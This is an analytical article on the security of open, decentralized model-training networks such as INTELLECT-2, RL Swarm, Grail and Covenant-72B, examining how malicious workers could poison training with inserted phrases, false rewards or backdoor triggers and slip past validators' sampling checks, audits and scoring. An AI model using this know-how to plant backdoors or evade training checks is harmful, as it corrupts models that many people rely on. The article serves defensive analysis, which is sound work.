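In the token-sampling check, the validator examined the probabilities that the policy assigned to the tokens in a completion and looked for a cluster near 0. When the policy generates the text itself, most of the chosen tokens have probabilities near 1, and lower probabilities are progressively rarer. If a smaller model generated the text, a second cluster appears near 0, because that model often chooses tokens that are very unlikely under the policy.

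A text written entirely by another model would probably fail. But if an attacker inserts a six-token phrase into a 6,000-token answer written by the policy, only 0.1% of the tokens are foreign, probably too few to form a cluster. Jaghouar and colleagues don't give the threshold, so the exact limit is unknown. The top-50 test of Blagoev and colleagues is stricter in this respect because a text fails it if even one token is unlikely.

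Neither check stops a worker from drawing many completions and submitting only the ones it prefers, since these have ordinary endings and probabilities. To prevent this, the network would have to fix the random numbers the worker uses for sampling, as well as those that select its problems.

### Rewards from the worker's machine

The bounds on reported rewards and advantages catch absurd values, such as a reward of a million, but a reward of 1 for a wrong answer is within any sensible bounds. Jaghouar and colleagues describe no step in which a validator or the trainer recalculated the rewards or advantages, so a worker may have been able to give the maximum reward to any text.

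Recalculating the rewards and advantages would have taken little compute for most problems. About 259,000 of the 285,000 problems were mathematical, and a program can compare a final answer with the correct one almost instantly. The length penalty requires only a token count, and the advantages follow from the rewards by simple arithmetic.

The other 26,000 problems asked for computer programs, which a reward function has to run against tests. INTELLECT-2 ran these programs on the workers' machines, in sandboxes meant to limit what the code could do. Running them there kept unknown code off the trusted cluster. But a worker controls its own machine, so it could report that a failing program had passed. A trainer that runs the tests itself can trust the rewards, but it needs strong protection against malicious programs. Jaghouar and colleagues expected to need better isolation for harder tasks,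 such as those that use a file system.

### Audits and penalties

To save time, the validators verified only random subsets of the submitted data. This can be enough to deter freeloaders. Suppose the validators check one file in ten, and a worker saves $1 per file by using a cheaper model but loses a $20 deposit if caught. The expected penalty is $2 per file, so cheating loses money on average.

A saboteur may accept the financial loss, but it still has to avoid expulsion for long enough to influence the policy. If it submits 100 files that would each fail a check, the chance that none of them is checked is about 0.003%. Auditing more files doesn't help if they would pass every check, which might be true of files with false rewards or a short inserted phrase.

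Expulsion also works only if returning is difficult. If a new address costs almost nothing, the attacker loses little more than the time spent registering again. A deposit makes repeated attempts more expensive.

### A network without a central trainer

Other open networks divide the work differently.

| Network | What outsiders send | Who computes rewards | Who computes the update | Main filter |
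|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | Completions, rewards and advantages | The worker; no recalculation described | Central trainer | Proofs, sampling checks and bounds |
| RL Swarm | Questions, answers and completions | Each recipient, using the sender's answer | Each recipient, for its own model | The recipient's choice of data |
| Grail | Completions with proofs | Validators check the results | Central trainer | Validators' checks |
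| Templar and Covenant-72B | Compressed changes to the weights | Nobody; training uses text prediction | Each worker, before averaging | Tests of each update's effect |

Gensyn's RL Swarm network uses SAPO. Participants may train different models, so a proof has no single policy to refer to. Amico and colleagues suggest that people could also write some of the completions. A recipient's main protection is that it can choose which outside completions to use.

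Training on fewer completions from other machines can reduce reward. In a controlled test without malicious participants, Amico and colleagues trained eight small models on puzzles for 2,000 rounds. Each model trained on eight groups of completions per round and ignored outside groups in which every completion had scored the same. Compared with models that trained alone, total reward was 52% higher when two of the eight groups came from other machines, 94% higher with four, and 68% higher with six. Performance also fluctuated more with six.

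The best result came from taking half of the training data from others. With that split, an attacker who supplied 10% of the usable outside groups would supply about 5% of each honest model's training data.

Amico and colleagues also found that they could drop a separate reward for correct formatting, because the right format spread through the group almost immediately without it. Correct formatting still helped a completion earn its reward, which an irrelevant phrase does not do. But such a phrase can spread the same way if it appears in other machines' successful completions.

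Thousands of people joined a public demonstration of RL Swarm. Their models sampled other participants' completions uniformly at random, without filtering out uninformative ones. A participant's influence therefore grows with the number of completions it posts, and Amico and colleagues describe no limit on that number. A recipient could reduce the advantage of posting more by sampling a participant first and then one of that participant's completions, but an attacker could then register more participants.

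### Networks that accept updates

Templar and Covenant-72B let outside workers send updates to the weights. Both networks did pre-training, which teaches a model to predict ordinary text, so they had no rewards or advantages. They are useful for comparison because they show what an open network has to check when workers compute the updates.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, the scoring system that Templar used to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The network ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in tokens, and anyone could join. Each worker trained on text and published a compressed change to the weights, $\Delta$. A validator applied a scaled-down version of the change and measured how much the model's loss fell on a random sample of text:

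$$\text{LossScore} = L(\theta) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta)$$

A positive score meant the change helped. The scores varied a lot between rounds, so the validator used them to rank the workers and kept a rating for each worker, as in competitive games. It also measured the loss on text it had assigned to each worker. An honest change should help more on the assigned text than on other text, while a change copied from another worker shouldn't. The 15 workers with the best overall scores contributed equally to the update.

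Five workers per round took the loss test. In a network of 30, each would take it once every six rounds on average. More workers went through checks that took less compute, which tested whether a submission arrived on time, had the right format and came from a machine with up-to-date weights. Each failure cut one part of the worker's score by a quarter.

Lidin and colleagues recognised that a single very large submission could disrupt training before the worker's score fell. Gauntlet therefore rescaled all contributions to the same length before averaging them. It then kept only the sign of the average for each weight, so every weight moved by the same amount. They report that the rescaling greatly reduced the influence of misbehaving workers.

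Rescaling prevents an attacker from replacing the model by multiplying its submission by a large factor. But under the sign rule, when the honest contributions to a weight nearly cancel, one worker can decide which way the weight moves, and it still moves by the full amount.

Lidin and colleagues also acknowledge that the scoring system may miss malicious behaviour. A backdoor is a likely case, because a change that plants one while improving ordinary prediction can get a good score if the validator's sample doesn't contain the trigger.

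*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using the same system to train a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants needed no approval, but each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. Workers trained for 30 steps between submissions, and the system scaled their contributions relative to the median length.

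On average, 24.4 workers submitted a change in each round and 16.9 contributed to the update. If all the contributions had the same length, each contributing worker supplied about 6% of the update. An attacker among them could choose the direction of its 6% weight by weight, although its change had to go through compression and score well enough to be selected.

Stored text is better evidence of an attack than stored weight changes. If an operator discovers a strange phrase in the finished model, it can search the stored completions for the phrase and find out who submitted it first. A stored change to 72 billion weights has no readable phrase to search for, so finding the source of a backdoor would be much harder.

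### Payment for completions

Grail combines INTELLECT-2's division of work with Bittensor's payments. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a network in which outside machines generate completions, validators verify them and decide how much each machine earns, and a deliberately centralized trainer updates the model. Proofs tie each completion to a particular model and input. For a task that involves writing GPU code, the validators run the code themselves, so a worker can't simply report that its program works.

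Blagoev and colleagues wrote that they knew of no active decentralised reinforcement learning system that paid its participants, but Grail's developers describe it as such a system.

Paying workers makes cheating more attractive, because a worker who saves computation earns more for the same expense. It can also help fund sabotage, because a malicious completion that passes every check earns as much as an honest one.

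Gauntlet's payments were designed to discourage people from running many weak machines. A worker's share of the payment grows with the square of its score, measured from the lowest score in the network. Someone who splits their hardware between two workers, each with half the score, therefore earns half as much in total. But the 15 selected workers have equal influence on the update, whatever they earn, so an attacker who cares only about influence would still gain from a second selected worker.

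### What a run without a reported attack shows

The networks' own papers mention some misbehaviour but give few details. In the Covenant-72B run, Lidin and colleagues filtered out submissions that looked poor or dishonest, including suspected copies, but don't say how many. The gap between 24.4 active workers and 16.9 contributors doesn't show how many either, because the system accepted at most 20 contributions per round and could reject honest work of low quality. Jaghouar and colleagues don't report how many files the validators rejected or how many workers they expelled.

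The finished models provide some evidence against a severe availability attack, since an attack that made a model useless would have shown up in its scores. INTELLECT-2's rewards rose during training, and it scored 78.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 76.6% for the model it started from. Its score for following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%, which Jaghouar and colleagues think happened because they trained it only on mathematics and code.

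A targeted attack might not have shown up in benchmark scores, because a math benchmark doesn't penalize an irrelevant phrase and will almost never contain a secret trigger. In RL Swarm's public demonstration, a central judge tested each model on puzzles, but it also scored only the answers.

Even a collapse would have been hard to attribute to a malicious worker. One cause of the collapses in Jaghouar and colleagues' own tests was a tool that sped up the training program, which they then switched off. An operator who saw a similar collapse in an open run would have had good reason to suspect a software fault first.

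The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because someone has to notice an attack and publish it. Suppose half of all runs contained a targeted attack and operators noticed one in ten of those attacks. Each run would then have a 5% chance of containing a detected attack, and ten runs would contain no detected attacks about 60% of the time.

Past participants may also differ from future ones. People who join an early experiment may have little reason to sabotage it, but that could change if many people came to rely on the resulting model. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors to INTELLECT-2 by name or online handle, and at least one handle matches an author's name. Covenant-72B had at least 70 participants over the whole run.

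An operator could measure its protection directly by attacking its own network. Without telling the people who run the checks, it could add a worker that inserts a harmless phrase into its completions. It could then record what share of those completions reached the trainer and how often the phrase later appeared in the policy's own answers.
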